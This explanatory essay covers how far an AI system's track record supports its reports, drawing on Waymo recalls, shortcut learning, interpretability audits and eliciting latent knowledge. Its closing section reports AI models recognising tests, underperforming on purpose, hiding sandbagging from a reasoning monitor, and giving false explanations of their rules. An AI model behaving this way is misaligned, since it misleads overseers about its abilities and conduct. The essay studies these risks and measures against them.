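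Other checks look for faults in the sensor or the software while the system is running. In June 2025 the Japanese lunar lander Resilience crashed after its laser range finder gave wrong altitudes in the last few kilometres of the descent. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) mentions the crash as a reason to monitor such systems better. One of the paper's checks counts the distinct points the software can pick out in an image. The count drops if the camera faces a smooth surface, but other faults can trigger the same check.

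Han and colleagues tell the faults apart by first measuring how the checks respond to each one in controlled conditions. While the robot is working, they compare the live results with those responses and revise the probability of each fault. If two explanations remain likely, the robot can move in a way that should distinguish them. For example, a robot that can pick out very few points might turn its camera. If the number of points recovers, the surface was probably the problem, but if it stays low, the lens may be damaged.

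The method covers only the faults engineers have listed, and it assumes at most one occurs at a time. It also uses intermediate results from the perception software, which the buyer of a sealed product may not be able to get. A system can also pass every check and still make a false report, since it may report a mannequin as a person even when the picture is sharp and detailed.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

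Waymo's driverless cars faced new operating conditions in November 2025, when the company opened freeway rides to the public. Knutsson writes in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that construction zones can be hard for such cars because lanes, cones and signs change quickly. Waymo's good injury record excludes freeways, so it provides little evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes at freeway speed.

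According to a recall report Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, one car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

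Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or both. Only the first is a failure of perception. In the second, the car may have driven into a construction zone that its software had correctly reported. A count of incidents doesn't separate the two causes, so it can't give the error rate of the car's reports about closed lanes.

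Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles. From June 16 it installed software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. It began to resume freeway driving on June 25. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. A day later, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were slowing the traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), state officials noted that three cars had entered a construction zone "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then paused freeway driving elsewhere too.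 It said there had been no injuries or collisions.

There were 13 listed incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, before the update, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, after it. The update had not solved the problem, but it may still have helped. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so a fair comparison would need the number of closures its cars encountered in each period.

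Before Waymo's cars return to its freeways, California wants evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. To claim with 95 percent confidence that a car enters at most one closure in 100, Waymo would need its cars to encounter 299 different closures without entering one. A thousand cars that avoid the same well-marked closure on one night provide little more evidence than one car. Until there is a better remedy, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, which restricts them to conditions more like those in which they built their record.

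### How much of the record survives an update

Waymo's school-bus recall also shows why a fix needs its own track record. Some cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. In December 2025 Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, that all the affected vehicles already had new software, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two on January 12 and 14, 2026.

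In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. That may be partly because Waymo's cars have driven a great many miles in the long period since then. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that on November 6 Waymo finished installing the remedy for another recall, of cars that fail to obey police officers directing traffic. That remedy had hardly any record in ordinary use when the company announced it.

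Experts can't tell by inspection why an updated neural network gives a different answer from the old version, a problem Hatherley calls *update opacity*. A doctor may enter the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and get different diagnoses. Copies of one system can also diverge if two hospitals each update their copy on their own data. The size of a change doesn't predict its effects, since adding data can lower accuracy, and even presenting the same training data in a different order can produce a noticeably different network.

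Hatherley argues that retesting doesn't fully solve this, because users have learned when to trust the old version. One measure of the disruption is the *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right on 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right on 970, including 931 of the original 950. The compatibility score is 931/950, or 98 percent. The new version is more accurate, but it makes 19 mistakes on cases where users had good reason to trust the old one. Hatherley cites 2019 research by Bansal and colleagues in which people working with a system made worse decisions after an update until they learned how the new version behaved.

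Users do need to know where the new version fails. They don't necessarily need to know why it differs from the old one, because testers can compare the two. If the new version is wrong about a case, either the old version was wrong too or the two gave different reports. Therefore

new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of cases on which the versions differ

Testers can measure how often the old and new versions differ without any reference answers, by running both on the same fresh photographs. If the old version's record supports an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the versions differ on 20 of 100,000 photographs, the new version's error rate is at most about 1.2 in 1,000.

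If the update changes more reports, somebody has to check the differences. Take the plate reader that was right 96.2 percent of the time, and suppose that an update changes 2 percent of its readings. Testers check 400 of the changed readings, chosen at random. The new version is right on 240, the old one on 120, and neither on 40. The update has therefore changed accuracy by

0.02 × (240 − 120) / 400 = 0.006

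or 0.6 percentage points, bringing it to 96.8 percent. That took 400 checks, and the other 98 percent of readings needed none, since both versions are right or wrong together on those.

The old figure must still hold for the photographs used to compare the versions. Testers should also compare the new version with the one originally tested, not just the previous one, or many small changes could add up unnoticed. And the supplier has to let customers run the old version alongside the new one, which a company that updates its software remotely may not do.

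### Opponents who choose the inputs

Car thieves have a reason to make a plate reader fail. Suppose it always misreads one kind of photograph, which makes up one in a million of those from ordinary traffic. A random test of 2,995 plates has only a 0.3 percent chance of including one. The city's accuracy figure is still right for ordinary drivers, who hardly ever run into the problem. But someone who discovers the weakness and can reproduce it will defeat the reader nearly every time.

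The planted-plate test of sensitivity has the same limitation. Testers put the plates of ordinary cars on a hotlist and drive the cars past the camera, but they don't hide the plates as some thieves do. If the plate reader finds 99 percent of cars with unaltered plates, but 30 percent of thieves cover or swap their plates and it finds none of their cars, its sensitivity to stolen cars is 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69 percent.

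University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a weakness of this kind in machines that judge distance by comparing the images from two cameras. Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two universities in Japan, found that repeated visual patterns can make an object seem nearer or farther away than it is, which could cause a car to brake for no reason. An attacker could exploit this, but Rampazzi points out that it can also happen naturally, for instance with the regular stripes of a fence.

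A random test on ordinary roads will include fences as often as cars pass them, but it won't show how often the system will be wrong when somebody is trying to mislead it. Comparing several systems may not help either, because the team found the same weakness in different sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Two of them could report the same wrong distance. A sensor that measures distance in another way, such as radar, would probably be a better check.

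Rampazzi's team also developed defences and tested them in simulations and on a real vehicle. They changed how the software handles repeated patterns instead of just training it on more examples. This deals with the cause of one known weakness, but an opponent can look for others.

Organisations can hire people to look for weaknesses before an opponent does. These tests, like any stress test, don't give an error rate. If a skilled team spends 200 hours trying to fool a number-plate reader and fails, that is some evidence that opponents with similar skill, equipment and time will fail too. It is much weaker evidence about someone who can buy the same camera and practise on it for a year. An update can introduce a weakness that the team looked for and didn't find in the old version, so the new version should be tested again.

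## Right answers produced for the wrong reasons

Suppose a plate reader also reports which state issued each plate. One version of the software reads the state's name. Another uses the plate's colours, which works because nearly all plates in this city with a given colour scheme come from a single state. Both versions name the right state for 98 percent of test plates. Then a neighbouring state adopts similar colours, and the colour-based version starts to get that state's plates wrong.

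The colours are a *shortcut*, a pattern that leads to right answers in the checked cases but isn't what the report is about. The test couldn't reveal the shortcut because the name and the colours nearly always went together. This is *underspecification*, the problem Duede raised, in which many systems fit the same test results but behave differently elsewhere.

A shortcut makes it harder to judge whether a new case is like the checked ones, even when the track record is accurate. The second version was right 98 percent of the time, and would have stayed so if no state had changed its plates. An officer would compare the light, the road and the camera, and find that nothing had changed. The new plates differ from the old ones in a way that matters only to software that relies on colour.

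### Fifty copies of one network

A number called the random seed fixes some of the arbitrary choices in training a neural network, such as the random values it starts from. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on damaged versions of the same pictures, and on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

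| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The ordinary test has 50,000 pictures, so luck alone could produce differences as small as those in the first row. On pixelated pictures, two copies picked at random typically differed by nearly three points, which is too much to be luck. A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on damaged ones.

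The seed still mattered much less than the damage. Every copy did far worse on pixelated pictures, by about 56 points on average. A larger network, trained on far more pictures, averaged 55.5 percent on the pixelated ones. Its copies differed less than the ResNet copies on those pictures but more on pictures with changed contrast.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies did about equally well on photographs from familiar types of camera, but their scores varied more on a type missing from the training data. Two copies whose confidence matched their accuracy about equally well on the familiar cameras differed markedly in this respect on the new one. A similar test on skin conditions was less conclusive. Accuracy varied between copies more than chance would suggest for only one of four skin types, and one such result in four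 comparisons isn't surprising.

A later paper, *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), was more encouraging about ordinary test scores. John Miller and colleagues compared many different models and found that those with better scores on familiar pictures usually did better on unfamiliar ones too. This fits the earlier result, because Miller's models differed widely in accuracy while the 50 copies were practically tied. The relationship was weaker for some kinds of artificial damage and for tissue slides from different hospitals. A standard score can therefore help a buyer tell a good model from a poor one, but it is little help in choosing between two good ones.

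### The hospital in the X-ray

A 2018 study of pneumonia detection by John Zech and colleagues shows how much a medical system can gain from a shortcut. They trained neural networks with a published design on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2 percent of the NIH's and 1.0 percent of Indiana's.

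A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

A program that ignored the lungs, and simply rated every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, would have scored 0.861 on the first test. In the whole collection, about 92 percent of the pneumonia images from the two places came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 percent of the other images came from the NIH. The area under the curve is based on pairs with one image of each kind, and the program ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 73 percent, of these correctly by hospital. In another 25 percent both images come from the same place and the program has to guess. That gives

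0.73 + 0.25/2 ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images. Maps of the areas that most influenced its answers often highlighted a corner of the image, where technicians place a small metal marker.

To test whether the pneumonia network used the hospital as a clue, the researchers chose training images to vary how common pneumonia was at each of two hospitals. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When it was ten times as common at one, the network's score on new images from the training hospitals rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana.

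The size of the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is uncertain because the Indiana collection had only about 40 cases of pneumonia. The 95 percent confidence interval for the lower score is 0.745 to 0.885. Even 0.745 is well above 0.5, so the network had also learned something about lungs. A doctor at Mount Sinai needs to know how well the network separates one Mount Sinai patient from another, which the combined score of 0.931 doesn't measure. Scoring each hospital separately would measure it, since the program that ignores lungs gets exactly 0.5 within any one hospital.

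### Outlines without texture

Image classifiers may also rely on texture as a shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes pictures in which Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and colleagues filled the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while four image classifiers leaned towards "elephant". In a similar experiment, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports that one network's first answer matched the outline for only five of 40 objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) suggests this happens because a network could in principle recognise the objects in ImageNet by texture alone. If so, a high ImageNet score can't show that a network recognises shapes.

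In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a much broader test in the journal *iScience*. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), they compared people with more than 200 neural networks of many designs, using altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which kept its inner details but destroyed its outline. All the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was available, and none fully matched the human pattern of results across all conditions.

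*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports a smaller comparison, again pairing one object's outline with another's texture. Five leading networks named the object that matched the shape in 35 percent of trials and the one that matched the texture in 27 percent. People named the object that matched the shape in 87 percent. The researchers told people which of the two to name but gave the networks no such instruction. This can't explain the whole gap, because the networks gave one of the two right answers in only about 61 percent of trials.

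*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) presents the weakness as structural rather than a matter of data, but also reports that the study's leading hypothesis attributes it to training on large collections in which texture and label go together. The 2018 texture paper had already shown that training matters. Retraining a network on pictures with misleading textures raised the share of its shape-or-texture choices that followed shape from 22 to 81 percent.

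Both Voss and ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) raise the question of driverless cars. The experiment doesn't give an error rate for them, since they encounter few pure silhouettes and many also carry radar or laser sensors, but it does give testers a reason to check how the cars handle pedestrians against a low sun. The result also matters to anyone who judges by eye whether a new picture is like the checked ones. People recognize a silhouette of a cat about as easily as a photograph of one, so they may not notice that the silhouette is a new kind of picture for the system.

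### Testing for a suspected shortcut

Testers can expose a shortcut without opening the system, usually by separating the suspected feature from the thing the report is about. The most direct way is to change only that feature. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious moles. Julia Winkler and colleagues exposed this in 2019 by showing the network pictures of the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. It also found all 23 melanomas with ink, one more than without it, so a test that counted only the cancers it found would have made the ink look helpful.

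This kind of test can reveal errors even without reference answers. Ink doesn't change what a mole is, so if the report changes when somebody adds ink, one of the two reports must be wrong. Therefore

error rate without ink + error rate with ink ≥ share of reports that change

At least 41 of the 107 harmless moles got a different report once they had ink around them. A tester who didn't know the moles were harmless could still conclude that the error rates with and without ink added up to at least 38 percent. The real total was 70 percent, because some moles were reported wrongly both times. The tester has to be sure that only the ink changed, and a digital edit can leave traces that affect the answer. Drawing on the skin and taking a second photograph avoids that problem.

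When testers can't change the feature, they can look for cases that break the usual correlation. Software that identifies a plate's state only by its colours will be right about 98 percent of the time if 98 percent of plates with those colours come from the expected state. A random sample of 100 would contain only about two plates that could reveal this reliance on colour. If the tester picks 50 plates that fit the pattern and 50 that break it, the software's accuracy falls to 50 percent. The drop shows that the software relies on colour, though it doesn't measure the error rate on the road.

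Testing at a new site can expose a shortcut that nobody had thought of. The Indiana images, for example, could have exposed any shortcut that worked only at the first two hospitals. But the test misses shortcuts that also work at the new site. If doctors at a second skin clinic also circle suspicious moles, a network that relies on the ink will do well there too. And a lower score at a new site doesn't reveal its cause, as with the sepsis program at Michigan.

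All three tests require someone to guess what might be wrong. Comparing copies of a network, as in the ImageNet experiment, relies less on such guesses. Two ResNet copies gave different answers for 16 percent of ordinary pictures and 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures. Developers can use such disagreements, again without reference answers, to find cases where the training data didn't determine the answer. Customers normally can't do this, because they can't retrain the system. The comparison also fails when the shortcut works so consistently in the training data that every copy learns it. D'Amour and colleagues classify the ink marks as this kind of shortcut. A doctor who circles a mole may know things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would be less accurate on those photographs.

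### A look inside

If the hard part is knowing what to suspect, access to a system's internals might help even when it can't show whether a particular report is true. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. They argue that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and that tests of behaviour alone can miss serious faults. Their clearest example is a model that deceives its testers, but the argument also applies to shortcuts, since two networks can give the same answers by different methods. They also list false confidence, based on a partial or incorrect understanding of the network, as a risk of looking inside.

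It is hard to test whether today's methods add anything to ordinary questioning on a normal network, because nobody knows what rule the network follows. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the rules themselves. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts, such as the car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, which used between one and four of the facts. A third of the copies also learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation that named other facts, and the rest learned no explanation.

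An AI auditor then saw a copy's answers to ten random questions and had to predict its answers to 90 more. Some auditors also received the copy's explanation or the output of one method for reading its internals. The table shows the share of answers the auditors predicted correctly.

| What the auditor had besides the ten answers | Copies with no trained explanation | Copies that explained truthfully | Copies that explained falsely |
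|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The copy's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the copy for its reasons was the most effective method when the copy told the truth, but it made the auditor slightly worse when the copy didn't. Only two internal methods helped consistently: *gradients*, which measure how strongly the answer would respond to a small change in each fact, and *relevance patching*, a refined way of tracing the answer back to the facts. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can try to name, didn't help. Neither did circuit tracing, which maps how such features influence one another. Zhong and colleagues found that the unsuccessful readings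 they analysed mostly reflected which fact was present and hardly reflected whether it affected the decision.

A gain of four or five points is modest, and better analysis of behaviour could achieve part of it. A simple program that saw only the ten answers, but knew the form of the rules, correctly predicted 77.1 percent of answers from the copies without explanations and 78.5 percent from those that explained falsely. The second figure is almost as high as the one for relevance patching. When a rule used four facts, no method got much above 60 percent, where guessing would get about 50.

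Relevance patching helped more with identifying what the system bases its answers on, which is the most important task in a search for shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues scored how well each auditor identified the facts in the rule, with 100 for naming all of them and no others. For copies without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6 to 78.4. With three answers instead of ten, its advantage in predicting the rest also grew, to about ten points.

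However, the auditors had to work with random questions, so the experiment didn't compare internal methods with the tests that changed one feature at a time. If a rule uses only one fact, a tester could usually find it with 11 chosen questions, a starting one and ten more that each change a different fact by a large amount. Rules that combine several facts would take more questions, because changing one fact may have no effect until another changes too. The models also read short lists of facts. An image such as an X-ray has no such list, so a tester would have to decide what counts as a feature before changing each one in turn.

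An internal method could suggest what to test first, and a wrong suggestion would waste only one test. The maps in the pneumonia study highlighted the metal marker, so the obvious next step would be to cover it and see whether the reports change. That test alone couldn't rule out that the network was using the hospital as a clue, because many other parts of the image also revealed which hospital it came from.

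## Reports on facts that the checkers cannot see

Testers detect a shortcut by finding cases in which it gives wrong answers. They can't do this if the shortcut is to report whatever the testers would believe. The system's reports are then false only when the testers are also wrong, so the testers mark the false reports as correct.

### The diamond in the vault

The best-known example comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow the system's complicated plans. The system predicts what the camera would show under each possible plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video would look good to a person. But the video would also look good if the plan replaced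 the diamond with a copy or interfered with the camera.

To predict such a video correctly, the system has to take the swap into account, so its internal calculations must reflect the swap in some way. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train it on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters could result:

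- The *direct translator* puts the system's own picture of the room into words.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan, and gives that as its answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares their answers in two situations that look the same on camera. The table adds an ordinary theft as a third case.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Translator: is it there? | Simulator: is it there? |
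|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacked the camera and took it | A diamond | No | Yes |

An owner who has only the camera would mark both reporters right in the first two cases. In the hacked case, the owner would mark the simulator right and the translator wrong.

### Why a longer record doesn't help

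A *checkable case* is one for which somebody can obtain a reference answer. Suppose the owner collects a long record of checkable cases and wants to know which reporter is in the vault. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds of translator to simulator = old odds × (probability of the record from a translator / probability of the record from a simulator)

The two give the same answer in every checkable case, so the ratio in brackets is 1. An owner who began by thinking them equally likely should still think so after any number of correct reports.

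Mistaken reference answers make the problem worse, because the simulator repeats the owner's mistakes and so scores higher than the translator. Christiano and colleagues point out that training on such answers would favour the simulator.

The damage depends on how often hidden swaps happen. If they happen on one night in 10,000, even a simulator will be right on nearly every night, and the owner can reasonably believe a report about an ordinary night. But the vault system chooses its own plans. Suppose it considers 1,000 of them. In 990 the diamond visibly disappears, in nine it stays safe, and in one a copy takes its place. If the system picks at random from the ten plans that produce a good video, it will choose the swap 10 percent of the time, although the swap was only 0.1 percent of the options. Searching for results that look good makes misleading cases more common, as car thieves do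 when they look for a plate reader's weaknesses.

### Better sensors, later answers and better-informed checkers

The owner could install more sensors. If they put scales under the pedestal and secretly replace the diamond with a lighter glass copy, the translator should report that the diamond is gone, while a simulator of somebody watching the camera will report that it is there. One staged swap is strong evidence about which kind of reporter the owner has.

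However, a reporter could simulate somebody who has both the camera and the scales. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might produce misleading readings from all of them, and because it would be dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. Sending a person to look has the same limit. In the worst case they consider, the system incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

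The scales are more informative if nobody used them in training. Suppose a reporter was trained only on the judgements of camera watchers. If its reports match the scales on staged swaps that the camera can't show, it is probably not just simulating camera watchers. If its makers also trained it on readings from the scales, the match is much weaker evidence.

The owner can also wait until the truth is known. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of Neptune. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle found it by telescope within about one degree of the calculated place. The owner could similarly store tonight's reports and grade them when a jeweller examines the diamond years later. A reporter that simulated tonight's camera watchers would be wrong about any swap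 the jeweller discovered. A reporter that predicted what people would eventually find out would pass, but its reports would also be true in every case where people did learn the truth.

Some facts never become known. If the owner eventually learns the truth about 150 of 200 reports, and 148 of those were right, accuracy over all 200 could be anywhere from 74 percent (if the other 50 were all wrong) to 99 percent (if they were all right). The 50 unresolved reports may well differ from the rest, since they could include those about the facts that somebody tried hardest to hide.

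A third reply is to use checkers who know more than the people whose judgements trained the reporter. Christiano and colleagues imagine a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool coworkers watching the video, and then supplies the true answers. A reporter that simulates the watchers will fail this test, but one that simulates a person who thinks of everything the operator might have done will pass. That reporter will still be wrong about a swap that relies on physics no human understands. AI assistants could teach the checkers more physics, but the checkers might still not learn everything the system learned in training.

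Each reply therefore rules out one simulator and leaves a better-informed one. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. The Alignment Research Center applied the same standard when it offered prizes for new methods. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but described counterexamples to all the main types of proposal it discussed.

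Suppose developers trained a scan reader only on ordinary doctors' answers, and testers later find 50 scans that biopsies show those doctors misread. If the system agrees with the biopsy on 48 of them, it is clearly not just simulating those doctors. It might still fail on a disease that biopsies also miss, but most patients would be glad to have a scan reader as good as a biopsy.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest that anyone who had to use such a system now should train several reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any one of them reports interference. This works as long as at least one reporter reports each problem, though the owner will have to investigate some false alarms.

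### A theorem about training

In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues gave the problem a mathematical form using *causal influence diagrams*. Such a diagram shows the relevant facts, decisions and rewards as points, with arrows for what influences what. A simple version for the vault would have these arrows:

- from the diamond to the camera picture
- from the picture to the system's report
- from the picture to the evaluator's judgement
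- from the report and the judgement to the reward

The diamond does not affect the reward directly, because the people training the system can reward a report based only on what they observe.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time will be honest but occasionally wrong. A track record measures truthfulness, which is what a user mostly cares about, but the theorem is about honesty.

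The main theorem is that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The proof has four steps:

1. During training the evaluator is always right. A point for telling the truth and a point for matching the evaluator are therefore the same thing.
2. The best way to answer during training is also the same for both.
3. Now take a system that matches the evaluator under all conditions. It does as well as possible in training, so training may produce it.
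4. Under some other conditions the evaluator is wrong, and there this system gives the evaluator's wrong answer.

The third step assumes, as Friedl and colleagues state, that the training method is *indifferent* between systems that do equally well, meaning that, for all the developers know, any of them could be the result. Given this assumption, the conclusion isn't surprising. The theorem doesn't give the probability of the bad outcome, which could be one in two or one in a billion. It also doesn't cover a method that reliably favours honest systems for some other reason, such as their being simpler, though nobody has shown that any method does this.

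A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the system can learn to predict the mistakes, every "robustly capable" system, one that earns the highest possible reward under all conditions, will simulate the evaluator. Random mistakes needn't have this effect. If an evaluator marks 5 percent of answers wrongly at random, telling the truth still earns the most reward. But if the evaluator always mistakes glass for diamond, the system earns the most reward by reporting that a glass copy is a diamond. This theorem may be the more worrying one in practice because people's mistakes are often predictable, although no real system is robustly capable in this strict sense.

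Both theorems concern what training can guarantee with certainty before anyone tests the result. They don't measure the strength of the evidence from a track record, which never provides certainty. An owner who stages a swap that the evaluator would have missed, and gets a true report, learns something about that particular reporter. The proof explains why more tests of the kind used in training would not have taught the owner the same thing.

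Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so that "the diamond is on the pedestal" means the same to both. Their results don't settle what honesty would mean for a system that uses different variables.

### What a checker can tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the checker. Any checker, whether a person, a sensor or another AI system, sorts situations into groups that it can't tell apart. Mathematicians call such a sorting a *partition*. Suppose that the vault has a camera and a set of scales, and that one of five things is on the pedestal:

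| On the pedestal | Camera shows | Scales read |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond | A diamond | 10 g |
| An exact copy of the same weight | A diamond | 10 g |
| A glass copy | A diamond | 7 g |
| A pebble | A pebble | 10 g |
| Nothing | An empty pedestal | 0 g |

A checker who sees only the camera image can distinguish three cases: the diamond or either of its two copies, the pebble, and the empty pedestal. The checker must therefore give the same verdict for the diamond and both copies. If one system can tell the diamond from a glass copy and another can't, this checker can't confirm that difference between the systems.

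Adding the scales lets the checker tell everything apart except the diamond and the exact copy, even though the scales can't distinguish a diamond from a pebble. A second camera showing the same picture would add nothing, however sharp it was. Mahran proves that an extra checker adds something exactly when it separates at least one pair of situations that all the existing checkers confuse. Checkers that confuse the same situations are an extreme case of references that share their errors.

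Tests can therefore reveal that a system misses a distinction only if the checker can draw it. A plate reader that can't tell an 8 from a 9 must give the same reading for two plates that differ only in that character. If both plates are in the test, a checker who can tell them apart will find at least one error. If the reader passes every test, the checker learns only that it can draw all the distinctions the checker draws. It may be able to draw more, but a longer test won't show whether it can.

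The theory also covers systems that can influence what the checker sees. Suppose the guard system can make the camera show any picture but can't affect the scales, and the checker compares the two. If there is a pebble on the pedestal, the system can fool the checker by showing a diamond. It can't pass off the glass copy as the diamond, because the scales read 7 grams. It also can't hide an empty pedestal, because no object in the table looks like a diamond and weighs nothing. The system can use the camera to hide only differences that the scales miss. Mahran concludes that a source the system can't influence is worth more than deeper study of one it controls.

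These results depend on several assumptions. Mahran assumes that a system always gives the same answer to the same input and carries no memory from one test to the next. Where answers vary at random, a system that confuses two situations may pass by luck. Its chance of being right about both is at most 1/4, and after *m* independent tests of each it is at most

(1/4)*ᵐ*

so five tests of each leave less than one chance in 1,000. The theory also treats every pair of situations as either distinguishable or not, while a real checker can often tell two blurred characters apart on some days and not on others. And testers are sure to find a confusion only if they try both situations, which they can't do for every possible pair.

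The theory shows what a checker cannot rule out, but not that it is likely. A system that draws finer distinctions than its checker could hide them, but it would need a good idea of how the checker sees things and some tendency to hide them. The theory also allows for staged tests. An owner who puts the exact copy on the pedestal herself knows what is there without looking, so in that case she can tell the copy from the original even though the camera and the scales cannot.

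### Systems that behave differently when checked

Somebody checked every case in a track record. This matters only if the system behaves differently when nobody is checking. In that case, the second premise of the argument from past accuracy fails, because nobody has checked the new report.

Suppose a system is right 99 percent of the time when its input shows signs of a test and 80 percent of the time otherwise. If 90 percent of the test cases show such signs, its measured accuracy will be about 97 percent, but in real use, where nothing looks like a test, it will be right only 80 percent of the time. With more tests of the same kind, the tester would estimate the 97 percent figure more precisely but would still overestimate the system's accuracy in real use.

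Ordinary software has been designed to behave differently during tests. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests. The cars met the limits in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Language models can often recognise tests too. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model had an area under the curve of 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that believing a situation was a test made models less likely to take forbidden actions in secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded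 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

Other experiments concern models that underperform on purpose. Mahran summarises a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who told models to underperform on a test while a second AI system monitored their reasoning and answers. Among the successful attempts, the monitor approved 2 to 6 percent when the models didn't know about it, and 16 to 36 percent when they knew and tried to hide what they were doing, so it still caught most of them. In another 2025 study, by Tice and colleagues, a model told to do its best underperformed after finding a note that gave it a reason to do badly. It returned to full performance when the researchers deleted a phrase saying that its answers were being monitored.

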